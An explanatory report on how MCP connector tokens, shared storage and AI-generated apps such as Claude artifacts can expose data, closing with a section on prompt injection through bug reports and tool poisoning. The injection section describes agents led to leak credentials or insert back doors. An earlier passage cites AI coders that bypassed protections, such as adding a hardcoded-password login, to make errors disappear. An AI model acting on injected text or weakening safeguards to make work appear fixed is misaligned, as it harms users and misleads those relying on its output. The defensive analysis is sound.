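Anyone who has the link can see the saved list, which shows the issues as they were on the day it was saved. If the tracker's administrator restricts five of the issues a week later, they will disappear from Ben's live results but remain in the saved list.

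Snowflake CoWork applies different access rules to shared charts and shared conversations. A colleague needs access to a shared chart's source data to run its query. A shared conversation is a snapshot of the text, charts and tables, and anyone with access to the snapshot can read it, even without access to the original data. Snowflake therefore tells people to check a conversation for sensitive content before they share it. An author who is used to sharing charts could easily assume that conversations have the same protection.

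Snowflake saves a copy of even a live chart for each viewer, and refreshes the chart automatically if the viewer returns more than 12 hours after their last visit. A viewer who has lost access to the source data can't refresh the chart but can still see their last saved version. That version contains only what they had permission to see at the time, so it is less of a concern than a list saved with Ana's access.

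Data that a page fetches through one viewer's account can also reach other people. An artifact can keep data in storage shared by all its users, so if the release board saved its results there, Ben might be able to read issues it had fetched for Chloe. This problem is more visible in Claude Tag. When Ana lets Claude use her own connector in a channel, Claude works within her permissions, but everyone in the channel can read the answer it posts.

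Anthropic lets the member review every result before it appears, or only results that an automatic check flags as sensitive. The check looks for information such as passwords, pay and medical details. It doesn't compare the access of other people in the channel with that of the person who asked, so an ordinary issue title that Ben has no right to see could pass it.

How easily someone can withdraw a saved copy depends on where it is. Deleting the original conversation in Snowflake CoWork also deletes the shared snapshot and breaks its link. Ana can publish a new version of the board without the saved list, but that won't recover anything people have already copied. Databricks lets viewers download a dashboard as a PDF, which by default contains whatever the publisher's permissions allowed. Changing those permissions doesn't affect a PDF that a viewer has already saved or forwarded.

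## How access tokens are issued, checked and withdrawn

When Ben opens the release board, the tracker shows him only his 40 issues because Claude's request carries his access token. The limit holds only if the tracker's MCP server checks that token on every call and stops accepting it once Ben or his employer withdraws it.

In late November 2026, the newest specification listed on the Model Context Protocol blog was still the one from 28 July. Anthropic was rolling out support for it across Claude's products on the day it was released, so some connections may have followed older rules for a while.

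### From refusal to token

The client's first request has no token, so the tracker's MCP server refuses it with status code 401 and a header that gives the address of a document about the server. The header should also list the scopes the request needs, and under the Model Context Protocol specification the client should ask for those. If the header lists none, the client asks for all the scopes in the server's document. That list should cover only basic functions, but a careless developer could put every scope in it, and Ben would then have to approve far more than the board needs.

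The document also names the authorisation server, which may belong to the tracker company or to a separate sign-in provider. The client fetches a description of that server, including the addresses for signing in and obtaining tokens, and records the server's identifier, known as the issuer.

Next, the client needs an ID that the authorisation server will recognise. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) gives three ways to get one. Anthropic and the tracker company may have agreed on an ID in advance, and a client should try that option first. Companies with no earlier relationship would usually use a client ID metadata document. The ID is then a web address where the host publishes a document listing its name, logo and the addresses a browser may return to after sign-in. The authorisation server fetches this document and checks the request against it.

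The third way, dynamic client registration, lets a client register itself on the spot, but it is now deprecated. One drawback is that each installation typically gets its own ID, so an administrator may see hundreds or thousands of records for the same product, according to Model Context Protocol.

Before Claude's client opens the sign-in page in Ben's browser, it generates a long random string, the verifier, and computes its SHA-256 hash, the challenge. It sends only the challenge through the browser. To exchange the code from Ben's sign-in for a token, the client must also present the verifier, which the authorisation server hashes and compares with the challenge. Somebody who intercepts the code can't use it, because there is no practical way to work out the verifier from its hash. This method is called proof key for code exchange (PKCE). Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security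 Considerations* requires clients to stop if the authorisation server doesn't advertise support for it.

The client also includes a resource parameter in both the sign-in request and the token request. The parameter contains the address of the tracker's MCP server, where the client intends to use the token. An authorisation server that supports the parameter can then restrict the token to that address, called the token's audience.

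The authorisation server should include its issuer identifier in its response. Before sending the code, the client compares this identifier with the one it recorded earlier, and it must not send the code if the two differ. This guards against a mix-up attack, in which somebody who controls one authorisation server gets a client to send it a code from another. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), such attacks are more common where one client deals with many servers, as in MCP. If an authorisation server neither sends the identifier nor advertises it, the client may continue, though a future revision will probably make the identifier compulsory.

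The client may also receive a refresh token, which lasts longer than the access token and lets the client get new access tokens without sending Ben back to the sign-in page.

### What the host sends and the server checks

A call for the board's list looks roughly like this, with invented names and a shortened message:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.tracker.example
Authorization: Bearer <Ben's access token>
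MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: list_issues
Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "list_issues",
            "arguments": {"release": "4.2"},
            "_meta": {"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
                      {"name": "Claude", "version": "1.0"}}}}
```

The third line carries the token. The client must not put it in the web address, which server logs often record.

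Tokens come in different formats. Some are random strings that the server has to look up. Others are JSON Web Tokens, which contain readable fields and a digital signature that exposes any tampering. If the tracker used these, the main fields of Ben's token might be:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | login.tracker.example | The authorisation server that issued the token |
| `sub` | ben-4821 | The user |
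| `aud` | mcp.tracker.example/mcp | The MCP server that should accept the token |
| `client_id` | claude-client | The client that requested the token |
| `scope` | issues:read | What the token allows |
| `exp` | 10:00 UTC, 7 December 2026 | When the token expires |

The MCP server must confirm that it is the token's intended audience before it processes the request. It returns 401 if the token is invalid or expired, and 403 if the token is valid but lacks the necessary scope. The token identifies Ben but doesn't list his 40 issues. The tracker applies its own permissions to decide which issues he gets.

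A 403 response can lead to step-up authorisation. Suppose Ben's token for the chat service covers only reading, and he presses "Post update". The server rejects the call and names the scope needed for posting. If the host supports step-up authorisation, its client adds that scope to those it already requested and sends Ben back to the sign-in page. If he approves, the client repeats the call with a new token. It should retry only a few times before treating the refusal as permanent.

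The client combines the old and new scopes, so Ben doesn't lose one permission when he gains another, but his permissions tend to accumulate. The token belongs to Claude's connection, not the board, so a permission Ben grants for one button can outlast his visit to the page. After that, only the host's own rules prevent other applications from using that permission.

### Tokens at the wrong service

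People connect an AI product to many services, and some deserve less trust than others. Say Ben also connects a lunch-poll service that uses the same sign-in provider as the tracker. Claude sends the lunch poll's MCP server a token that identifies Ben. If the tracker accepted any valid token from that provider, whoever ran the lunch poll could present Ben's token to the tracker and read his issues. The audience check prevents this because the tracker rejects a token that lists the lunch poll as its audience.

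Token passthrough is a related fault, in which an MCP server forwards the host's token to another programming interface behind it. Many MCP servers sit in front of such an interface, and forwarding the token is an easy way to connect the two. The interface then has to accept tokens intended for a different service, so it can no longer use a token's audience to reject misuse. The specification forbids passthrough and requires the MCP server to use a separate token for the interface. Asana, which makes project-management software, similarly restricts tokens for MCP apps to its MCP server, which limits the damage if one leaks.

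These protections depend partly on the authorisation server. The client must always send the resource parameter, but the parameter has no effect unless that server supports it. Anthropic warns connector developers that some companies' sign-in systems can't pass the parameter on, and tells them to accept token requests without it. The MCP server must still check the token's audience, so its developers need another way to get the right value into the token.

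The specification uses Hardy's term, confused deputy, for a fault in some proxy servers. Such a proxy connects many AI products to an outside service under a single client ID. Once Ben has approved the proxy, the outside service may leave a cookie in his browser so that it needn't ask him again. If the proxy lets anyone register as its client, an attacker can exploit that approval. The outside service recognises the proxy and the cookie, so it skips its consent page, and the resulting authorisation code can end up with the attacker, whose client Ben never approved.

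To prevent this, the proxy must get Ben's consent for each dynamically registered client before sending him on to the outside service. Dynamic registration is now deprecated, but the attack still affects some proxies, according to Model Context Protocol.

### How the rules developed

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, didn't require authentication for remote servers because developers had designed it mainly for local tools. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes of the following year, and *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists those of July 2026.

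| Revision | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Introduced OAuth 2.1 for connections over the web, required PKCE and recommended dynamic client registration |
| 18 June 2025 | Added the document that points to the authorisation server, the resource parameter and the audience check |
| 25 November 2025 | Preferred client ID metadata documents and kept dynamic registration mainly as a fallback |
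| 28 July 2026 | Added the issuer check, tied a client's credentials to the authorisation server that issued them, and deprecated dynamic registration |

None of these revisions made authorisation compulsory for every server. It is optional in the June 2025 text from Model Context Protocol (2025) and in the current one. A server that offers only public weather data may not need authorisation, but it is also optional for a server that holds customer records.

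### How many servers ask for credentials

Zhou and colleagues searched for remote MCP servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They found 28,715 candidates, sent each the opening message of an MCP connection, and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used a fixed token or key.

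Most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations and didn't appear to hold sensitive data. One exception was a customer-records system its owner had meant for internal use. Anyone able to connect could query more than 5,000 records, including names, email addresses and phone numbers.

A second survey, Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026), produced a much higher figure. In July 2026, Padilla searched eleven sources, including package registries and MCP directories, and tested 414 servers, of which 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. This overstates how rare OAuth is, because Padilla left out servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error, which is how a server that follows the specification normally responds. A server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or key. In the one scan where Padilla counted servers whose tools needed no credential at all,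 106 of 464 (about 23%) were in that group.

Zhou and colleagues provide the better estimate for servers that anyone can find on the internet. Neither survey covers servers on private company networks, and both count an abandoned demo the same as a server with thousands of users, so they can't show what share of connector calls from Claude or ChatGPT uses OAuth.

Zhou and colleagues examined 119 servers that support OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each used it. On 114 of them, anyone could register a client with a return address of their choice, and 81 accepted sign-ins in which PKCE was missing or weakened. To take over an account using the first flaw, an attacker still has to get somebody to follow a deceptive link and complete the sign-in. The sample included only servers that supported dynamic registration, so the results may not apply to services that register clients in advance.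 The results also predate the July revision.

### Asana's failure to separate customers

A server can check every token correctly and still return the wrong data. Zhou and colleagues cite research by Huang and colleagues, who found that MCP servers commonly saved an authorisation and reused it for later tool calls, regardless of who made them.

In 2025, Asana had a bug with a similar effect, although public accounts don't identify the fault in the code. Asana released its MCP server on 1 May, apparently with the bug already present. According to the security company UpGuard (2025), users of the server might have been able to reach projects, tasks and other items belonging to other organisations. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* listed discussions and uploaded files among the information that could have leaked. Access permissions still limited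 the exposure, so the bug didn't open every customer's entire account.

Asana discovered the bug on 4 June and took the server offline. On its status page, it described the outage as maintenance on 5 June and mentioned a bug on 16 June, according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). That day it also notified customers, including every organisation with a user of the MCP server, and offered them logs to help determine whether anyone had seen their data. It asked them to delete any information they had received that wasn't theirs. Asana attributed the problem to its own code, not an attack, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited it.

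If the fault was in how the server retrieved or stored data, a stricter sign-in would not have prevented it. After checking the token, a server has to restrict every lookup to the person and organisation that the token identifies. The host can't easily compensate if the server fails to do this. If the tracker responded to Ben's call with another company's issues, they would arrive in the same form as his own, and the board would display them.

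Asana planned to restore the server in mid-June but required customers to reconnect it themselves, so that each could decide when to resume access.

### Signing in through an employer

So far, Ben has approved each service himself. OAuth's token exchange standard (RFC 8693) also lets a program trade one credential for another without a new sign-in. The program presents a token for the user and can add another for itself. The resulting token can include a field named `act`, short for actor, that identifies the program acting for the user. If a reporting program fetched issues for Ben, `sub` would identify Ben and `act` would identify the program. Without `act`, the token might not show that a program was acting on his behalf.

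The standard also allows a chain of programs, with earlier actors nested inside the current one. The service may record the whole chain, but it should use only the user and the current actor to decide whether to allow a call.

MCP's enterprise-managed authorisation extension uses token exchange to let a company control its employees' connections. It has been stable since 18 June 2026, according to MCP Directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* (2026). The extension relies on the company's identity provider, the system through which employees sign in to their work software. Administrators use this system to decide which groups of employees may access which MCP servers.

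When Ben signs in to Claude through his employer's identity provider, Claude can get a signed statement from the provider confirming his identity. Claude sends this statement to the tracker's authorisation server, which checks the signature, issuer, intended recipient, expiry time and user. If every check passes, the server returns an access token, and Ben doesn't have to visit a consent page for the tracker. The tracker's MCP server receives the same kind of token as it would after an ordinary sign-in.

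Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, Model Context Protocol reported when the extension launched. The first clients to support it included Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, and the first servers included those of Asana, Atlassian, Canva and Figma. Anthropic still describes its version as a beta, available to companies on its Team and Enterprise plans through a waitlist.

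Administrators gain a central record of access decisions, and employees are less likely to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. But Ben no longer decides whether to connect the tracker. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes a connector that is ready the first time an employee opens Claude. A shared board will then work for more colleagues without any setup, but it could also reach more accounts. Ben may not have to think about the connection until the host's approval prompt for the board appears.

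### What the service can tell about a call

The tracker can use Ben's call to identify him, the scopes he has granted and the tool requested, and often the host too. Asana, for example, lets administrators block individual MCP clients. But the client Ben authorised is Claude, and Ana's board is only a page that Claude runs, so the client ID in his token is the same whether a call comes from the board, another artifact or a conversation.

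The July 2026 revision recommends that clients also include their name and version in every request, in the `clientInfo` field shown above. This field identifies the client software, not an application that runs inside it. Because the client fills in the field itself, a service would need other evidence before relying on the name for an access decision.

Enterprise-managed authorisation has the same limitation. The identity provider puts a fixed client ID in every statement it issues for Claude, whichever page Ben has open. An `act` field could in principle name another party, but Anthropic's guide for connector developers doesn't describe using it to identify an artifact.

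MCP's authorisation rules, its list of July changes and Anthropic's guide don't define an identifier for individual generated applications. A host and a service could agree on one privately, but these documents don't describe this. With the published fields alone, the tracker can't let Ben read all 40 issues in a conversation while limiting Ana's board to the 10 in the next release, so the host has to make any such distinction.

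In an investigation, the tracker's log may record that Ben's account fetched 40 issues through Claude at 10:04, but the investigator would need Claude's records to establish that the board made the request. The July revision documents a standard way to send trace identifiers with calls, which can help match the two sets of records if both sides keep the identifiers. The match identifies the board only if the host's records name it.

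### Withdrawing access

Ben can usually withdraw access either by disconnecting the tracker in Claude or by removing Claude from the list of connected programs in his tracker account. Disconnecting in Claude stops Claude's calls, but the token may remain valid at the tracker. Anyone who had copied it could then keep using it until it expired or the tracker cancelled it. OAuth has a separate standard for cancelling tokens (RFC 7009), but MCP's authorisation rules don't require a client to use it when someone disconnects.

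Removing Claude in the tracker is therefore the safer choice if Ben suspects a leak, though it may not take effect immediately. A server that looks up each token can reject a cancelled one at once, but a server that checks only the signature and expiry time may accept it until it expires.

Short token lifetimes reduce this risk. The specification recommends them, and Anthropic gives one hour as an example. If someone stole a one-hour token 10 minutes after it was issued, it would work for at most another 50 minutes.

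Refresh tokens need more protection because a thief could use one to keep getting new access tokens. Some clients, such as programs on people's own computers, can't reliably store secrets securely. For these clients, the authorisation server must replace the refresh token after each use. If a thief has copied one, either the thief or the real client will eventually present a token that the server has already replaced, which the server can treat as a sign of theft.

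An administrator can also reduce what Ben sees without cancelling a token, by changing his permissions in the tracker.

When Ben leaves the company, closing his company sign-in account stops him from signing in again but may not cancel tokens that the tracker and chat service have already issued. An administrator may have to close his account or revoke his tokens in each service.

Enterprise-managed authorisation can simplify this. Claude holds a refresh token from the company's identity provider and uses it to request a fresh statement about Ben when needed. It can keep doing so until the provider cancels or otherwise rejects the refresh token. After that, Claude can't get new access tokens for any of Ben's services this way, and the existing ones expire on their own schedules. With one-hour access tokens, his access would end within about an hour. Anthropic tells developers to treat the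 refresh token as long-lived for now, and plans to let administrators apply their own lifetime policies later.

If Ana leaves instead and the board stays online, withdrawing her tokens won't stop it from calling the tracker for Ben and Chloe, because those calls use Ben and Chloe's own tokens. A tracker administrator who no longer trusts the board may be able to block Claude, but that would also stop every other use of Claude with the tracker. To disable only the board's access, someone has to change the board or its permissions in Claude.

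## Risks from the application's own code

The tracker checks Ben's token, and the sandbox restricts where Ana's board can connect. Within those limits, the board's code determines what happens. Ben sees a button labeled "Post update" and assumes it only posts an update. The host receives only the tool calls that the code makes when he presses it, and Anthropic doesn't describe any step that compares those calls with the label. The button could also close the selected issue if the tracker's connector has a tool for closing issues that doesn't need a person's approval each time.

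Ben also assumes that the board doesn't keep a copy of his issues for anyone else, and that tomorrow's version will behave like today's. He can't check this just by using the board, because a page that saved a copy could look exactly like one that didn't.

### Hostile authors, careless authors and mistakes by the model

Suppose the board does save every issue it reads somewhere Ana can look at it later. Ana may have asked for that to read issues that only Chloe can open. She may have asked for a board that remembers its last results and loads quickly for everyone, without thinking about who that includes. Or she may have asked for neither, and Claude chose the wrong place to keep the data. Ben and Chloe would see the same board in all three cases.

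On a company plan, a dishonest colleague risks being caught, because Anthropic records each publication in the company's audit log. Administrators can also retrieve the content of a particular version, so an investigator could read the code that ran on a given day. These records are less useful against an honest mistake, since nobody has a reason to look at them. The code may not have been checked before publication either. If Ana types a request for a new artifact, Claude Code normally publishes it without a permission prompt or an automatic review, though the page stays private until she shares it.

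Some people use AI building tools to make malicious applications. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found phishing sites made with Lovable, a service that builds websites from a description. The sites imitated Bank of America, FedEx and other brands. They targeted strangers and didn't need connectors, so they show little about how often a colleague would misuse a shared dashboard.

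In its guide to the older live artifacts from Cowork, Anthropic advises people to "only open shared artifacts from people you trust" and to treat someone else's artifact like a file from an unknown sender. It makes the same comparison for people who copy a published artifact's code into their own chat. The advice is sensible for a link from a stranger but harder to apply at work. Ben knows Ana and has good reason to trust her intentions, but he can't tell from that whether Claude wrote the board correctly or whether she checked it.

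### Shared storage

Whoever builds an artifact chooses between personal and shared storage for its data. A journal would normally use personal storage, while a game's leaderboard needs shared storage.

The 20-megabyte limit on text now applies only to "legacy" artifacts, those made in a chat before 16 September 2026. Newer ones can store 100 megabytes and 25,000 records by default, according to Anthropic. That is ample room for a release board to keep every issue it fetches.

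If the board's code saves those issues in shared storage, one viewer's permissions can determine what another viewer sees. When Chloe opens the board, it reads all 100 issues through her account and saves the list. When Ben opens it later, the code loads the saved list and shows him all 100, although the tracker would have given him only 40. As with a snapshot, the tracker can't block this or record what Ben saw. Ana could avoid the problem by having Claude keep the results in personal storage or not store them at all.

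The first time someone uses an artifact with shared storage, Claude shows a confirmation explaining that their data will be visible to its other users. The help page also advises checking an artifact's storage type before entering anything sensitive. That advice suits a form or a journal better than the release board, where Chloe enters nothing and the data comes from her tracker account. She would have to realise that "your data" includes issues the board fetched for her. Anthropic doesn't explain whether the confirmation returns if a later version starts saving a different kind of data.

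Anthropic's help pages report no case of anyone misusing shared storage in this way, and the published studies of AI-written applications looked at other kinds of flaws.

Correcting the code may not be enough to clean up afterwards, because a new version doesn't necessarily delete data that an old one saved. Unpublishing a legacy artifact permanently deletes all its stored data, but Anthropic doesn't say the same about newer artifacts.

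### Updates to a shared page

A shared artifact can change while Ben has it open, unless Ana has pinned the link to one version. Even a file from an unknown sender doesn't pose this risk, because it stays the same after it arrives.

When Ben trusts the board, he trusts everyone who can edit it, which may include people other than Ana. Besides the editors she names, the owner and editors of a shared folder can change any artifact she moves there, according to Anthropic. Claude can also republish a page repeatedly during a long task, so a new version may appear before anyone has looked at its code.

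Ben's earlier approval of the board's connectors may cover the new code. Anthropic says a person's choices when approving an artifact's tools carry over to later uses of that artifact, but it doesn't specify whether a new version that uses the same connectors leads to a new request. If there is no new request, Ben could approve the board on Monday and run quite different code under that approval on Friday.

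An update can also unintentionally weaken an application's security. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) traced 1,186 security flaws in AI-written applications to their causes. In 100 cases, the AI had fixed a visible fault by weakening or bypassing a protection. In one application, the normal login was producing an error, so the AI added a second login with a password written into the code. Another 110 flaws arose when the AI applied a protection in one place and missed others. In one case, it added a check for new requests but left 11 older routes unprotected.

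Both kinds of flaw are hard for a viewer to notice because the error message disappears and the application works again, which is what the person who asked for the fix wanted.

### Artifacts installed on a computer

The consequences of a bad update are greater for an artifact that somebody has installed as a desktop application, because it may have access to their files. Anthropic has three levels of permission for these applications:

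| Level | What the application can do |
|---|---|
| Default | Only what it could do in a browser |
| App permissions | Ask to use common features, such as notifications, shortcuts that work in other programs, and windows that stay on top |
| Full computer access | Ask for permission to run programs and read, change or delete files without asking each time |

InternetUA's *Claude запускає власні програми на Mac і Windows* (2026), citing Anthropic's help page, reports that an application allowed to stay on top of other windows can also read the mouse pointer's position across the user's screens. Even this middle level therefore reveals something about what a person is doing outside the application.

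Anthropic limits who can give full access to an application. On the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, it treats everyone else as an outsider, so an application shared by a friend usually can't get full access. On Team plans, people can install artifacts by default, but an administrator has to allow full access. On Enterprise plans, an owner must first turn on the installation feature. A colleague's application can therefore get full access on a company plan, which is the arrangement Ana and Ben have.

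According to InternetUA, Anthropic doesn't review applications before people install them and recommends giving full access only to those whose authors the user trusts. This means trusting every author, including anyone who edited the application later.

Each computer permission applies to only one version of an application. If Ana changes the board, Claude asks both Ben and Ana again before the new version can use their permissions. This is stricter than anything Anthropic describes for connectors on an ordinary artifact page. Asking again prevents Ana, or someone who has taken over her account, from getting permission for a harmless version and then replacing it with a harmful one.

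Parts of an application that come from another website are an exception. According to Anthropic, they can change without Claude asking for permission again, presumably because the artifact itself has no new version. Someone who gains control of the other website could therefore misuse the permission Ben gave.

Ben can withdraw full access through the application's Permissions menu. This stops any programs the application started but doesn't restore files the application changed or deleted. If Ben instead loses access to an application that Ana shared with him, its programs may take up to 20 minutes to stop.

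#### Tsai's objection

Full Disk Access, one of the broadest permissions in macOS, lets a program read files that the system otherwise protects. An installed artifact doesn't hold this permission itself. Viticci (2026) explains in *A Closer Look at Claude's Mac "Apps"* that the main Claude application has to be running because it performs every action for installed artifacts, including actions that need Full Disk Access. His test application was a launcher of about 900 kilobytes that contained none of the page's code.

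The software developer Michael Tsai objects to this design in *Claude's "Mac App" Artifacts* (2026). He points out that to give one small application access to something on a Mac, users have to give that access to the main Claude application, which can then pass it to all the others. He also worries that a bug might let unrelated programs gain access by posing as Claude's small applications, though he doesn't report finding one. Apple had just made its permission process more demanding for ordinary programs, and he thinks Claude gets around that process.

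Anthropic's permission levels partly address the first point. An installed timer left at the default level can't read Ben's files, even if he has given the main application Full Disk Access for a file manager. But only Claude can enforce that separation, because the main application holds the macOS permission. Similarly, the tracker can't identify which artifact made a call that comes through Claude. A serious flaw in Claude's own checks could therefore give every installed artifact whatever access the main application has.

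Tsai published his objection on 1 December 2026, a week after the feature launched, and the post includes no reply from Anthropic.

### Applications with their own database

When the release board fetches live issues, the tracker's permissions determine which ones Ben may read. If an application keeps its own records, as a ChatGPT Site can, no outside service controls access to them, so the application has to identify who is making the request and check whether that person may read or change the record.

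Suppose Ana builds a Site where each member of her team writes private notes about a release. The page shows her teammate Ben only his own notes, but he could bypass the page and request everyone's unless something checks his permissions before the data leaves the database. One way to do this is row-level security, a set of rules inside the database that determine which rows each user can access, such as "people may read only the notes they wrote". The rules still apply if the page's code is wrong, as long as the request has to go through them.

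#### Lovable and Base44 in 2025

Many applications built with Lovable send requests directly from the user's browser to a database, so they depend heavily on these rules. On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer found a Lovable-built site that returned its whole table of users to anyone who asked. He and a colleague then checked the home pages of 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. Palmer (2025) reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that 170 of these projects, about 10%, had inadequate rules, at 303 points of access in total. The exposed information included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys for other services.

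Palmer worked for Replit, a Lovable competitor, but an engineer at Palantir independently found the same problem and made it public in April. The 10% figure is probably low for the showcase, since the check covered only home pages and nothing behind a login. It can't be applied to all Lovable projects, because Lovable chose which ones to feature.

Palmer notified Lovable of the flaw on 21 March. On 24 April, Lovable released a security scanner that, by his account, checked whether a database had any row-level rules but not whether they were correct. He published the flaw on 29 May. Its public record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and includes Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. That position is common among hosting companies, whose customers usually know that a database needs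 access rules, but it is weaker for a product that people choose because they can't program.

In July 2025, the security company Wiz found that the registration system of Base44, another AI application builder, didn't enforce access restrictions. An author could restrict an application to invited colleagues who signed in through their employer, but an outsider who knew the application's ID, which wasn't secret, could still create an account and get in. Some of the affected applications handled personnel records and other personal information.

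People who built applications on Base44 could have been exposed without making any mistakes themselves, because the fault was in the platform. Central control also let Wix, which owns Base44, fix the fault for every application within 24 hours of the report. Wix found no evidence of abuse. Lovable's customers had faulty rules in their own databases, so a change to the platform couldn't simply correct them all.

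#### Applications left open to the public

Some data leaks because an application has no restrictions. In May 2026, Red Access told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. According to PPC Land, WIRED reported that the same research found more than 5,000 applications with essentially no security, of which close to 2,000 appeared to expose private data. The two accounts count different things, so neither gives a reliable rate.

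The companies disputed parts of the findings. Lovable and Base44 complained that Red Access had withheld the addresses they needed to investigate, and Base44 said the owners of two of the applications had deliberately made them public. Replit's chief executive argued that public applications are supposed to be accessible. Still, Axios opened several of the applications and found a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and complete customer service conversations from a British cabinet supplier.

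According to the researchers, some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting. Claude artifacts and ChatGPT Sites start out private, which should prevent this mistake. A private default doesn't stop an application from showing the wrong records to people who are allowed to open it.

#### Access-control errors in 2026

Deng and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of such errors. They collected 9,041 open-source applications from GitHub in which AI had written the first version and at least 90% of the code. All showed signs of the use of Claude Code or Lovable. Of these, 984 were web applications that anyone could reach online, and the researchers examined 200 of them, chosen at random.

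Two AI coding agents each reviewed every application with two sets of security instructions, producing 11,150 reports. The researchers removed duplicates, leaving 2,125 possible flaws. Another agent tested whether each flaw was exploitable, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers checked all of these and accepted 1,186.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw. The most common type was broken access control, which let people read or change things they shouldn't. The team found 339 such flaws across 64% of the applications.

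The researchers attributed most of these flaws (658 of 1,186) to unstated security rules, such as the need to check permissions on the server as well as in the page. They attributed only 9 to an unsafe instruction, though they could identify those only where the instruction survived in the project's files. It is difficult to tell a careless author from a mistaken model when the author doesn't ask for a permission check, the model doesn't add one, and the application appears to work.

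To see what helps, Deng and colleagues took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They tried eight setups three times per flaw, for 1,680 runs, all with models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family.

| Setup | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Middle model, short request | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
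| Agent has extra security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the code should be well structured | 22.9% |
| Request tells the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate. A detailed technical request nearly doubled it, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement about security. Using the stronger model instead of the middle one made almost no difference. In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned, the agent identified the risk but still delivered insecure code, often with a warning or comment in place of a fix.

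The study has no comparison group of similar applications written by people, so it can't show that AI makes more of these errors than people do. It also covers only public, open-source projects, and a company's internal dashboard may differ. The location of the errors also matters for Ana's board, because 261 of the 339 access-control flaws were in server-side code. An artifact has no server-side code, although shared storage can expose data in a similar way. A ChatGPT Site has server-side code, so the findings apply to it more directly.

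*BackendForge*, a benchmark from July 2026, gave models a written specification and tested the server programs they produced. The models handled many individual operations but struggled with authorisation, among other things. Having them check their own work helped somewhat, but they failed most of the tasks.

Automatic scanners may not find the flaws that the models miss. *ABSENTIA* (2026) tested two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, on 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source applications, and neither found any. Such tools are good at tracing untrusted input through a program to a place where it can do harm. A missing permission check leaves no such path to trace, because the fault depends on who should be allowed to do what. The paper's own tool, which first works out the permission rules from the application's code, found 19 of the 30, but only about half of the problems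 it reported were real.

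## Prompt injection through connected data

Better code can prevent the flaws described so far, but it can't control what people write in the tracker. Suppose Ana's company lets customers report bugs through a form on its website, and each report becomes an issue. The release board then contains text written by people who have no account at the company. If a language model reads that text, any of them could attempt a prompt injection.

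### Where a model reads the data

Claude may read customers' reports while it is still building the board, for example by fetching a few dozen issues to see what the tracker returns. At that point it can use anything Ana's session can reach, including her code and connectors, and it is writing code that her colleagues will run. An instruction hidden in an issue could therefore make Claude leak something from her session or change the board itself.

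Researchers have demonstrated such leaks in other coding tools. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes how the security company PromptArmor demonstrated one in 2025 against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A web page that looked like an integration guide led the tool to collect credentials and code from the user's project and send them to a malicious site. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* reported a similar flaw in Amazon's coding tool, where the misleading text was in the project files. For the attack to work, the user only had to open the project and send the agent a message.

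Such attacks can also aim to change the code. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that is asked to fix a bug and instead inserts a back door. On a shared board, a change like that would outlast Ana's session and run for every viewer.

Claude also reads the descriptions of a connector's tools, which come from the service. Hiding malicious instructions in them is called tool poisoning. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) cites a benchmark of 45 real MCP servers and 20 agents in which these attacks succeeded up to 72.8% of the time. The attacker must control the server's tools, so an established company's tracker is a less likely source of malicious instructions than a bug report from a stranger.

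Once Ana has published the board, a model reads the issues at view time only if the board calls one. Otherwise, an issue title that reads like an order just appears on Ben's screen as an odd title, provided the code displays it as text. (If the code let the browser run it, that would be an ordinary programming flaw and not prompt injection.)

If the board has Claude summarise the issues, the damage a hidden instruction can do depends on how the code uses the answer. If the code only displays it, the instruction might make Claude leave a serious bug out of Ben's summary. If the code posts the answer to a channel, or lets the model choose which tool to call next, the instruction can affect other people.

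A different session may also read the finished board. For example, Ben might give Claude Code the board's address and ask which bugs are still open, and the page could contain a snapshot that includes customers' text.

Another source of text is comments on the board, which can come from colleagues Ana has shared the artifact with, but not from people who have only a public link. If Ana asks Claude to read the comments, it lists every thread. According to Anthropic, only someone who can edit the artifact can send a comment to Claude and get a response from the session that published the artifact. Depending on Ana's permission mode, Claude may then read the thread and reply without asking her. These automatic replies stop once Claude has handled 60 such comments or activations on an artifact within an hour.

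As an ordinary viewer, Ben therefore can't start Claude's automatic replies. But he can write a comment that Claude reads when Ana asks for all the comments, and an editor could send Claude a thread that Ben has already written in.

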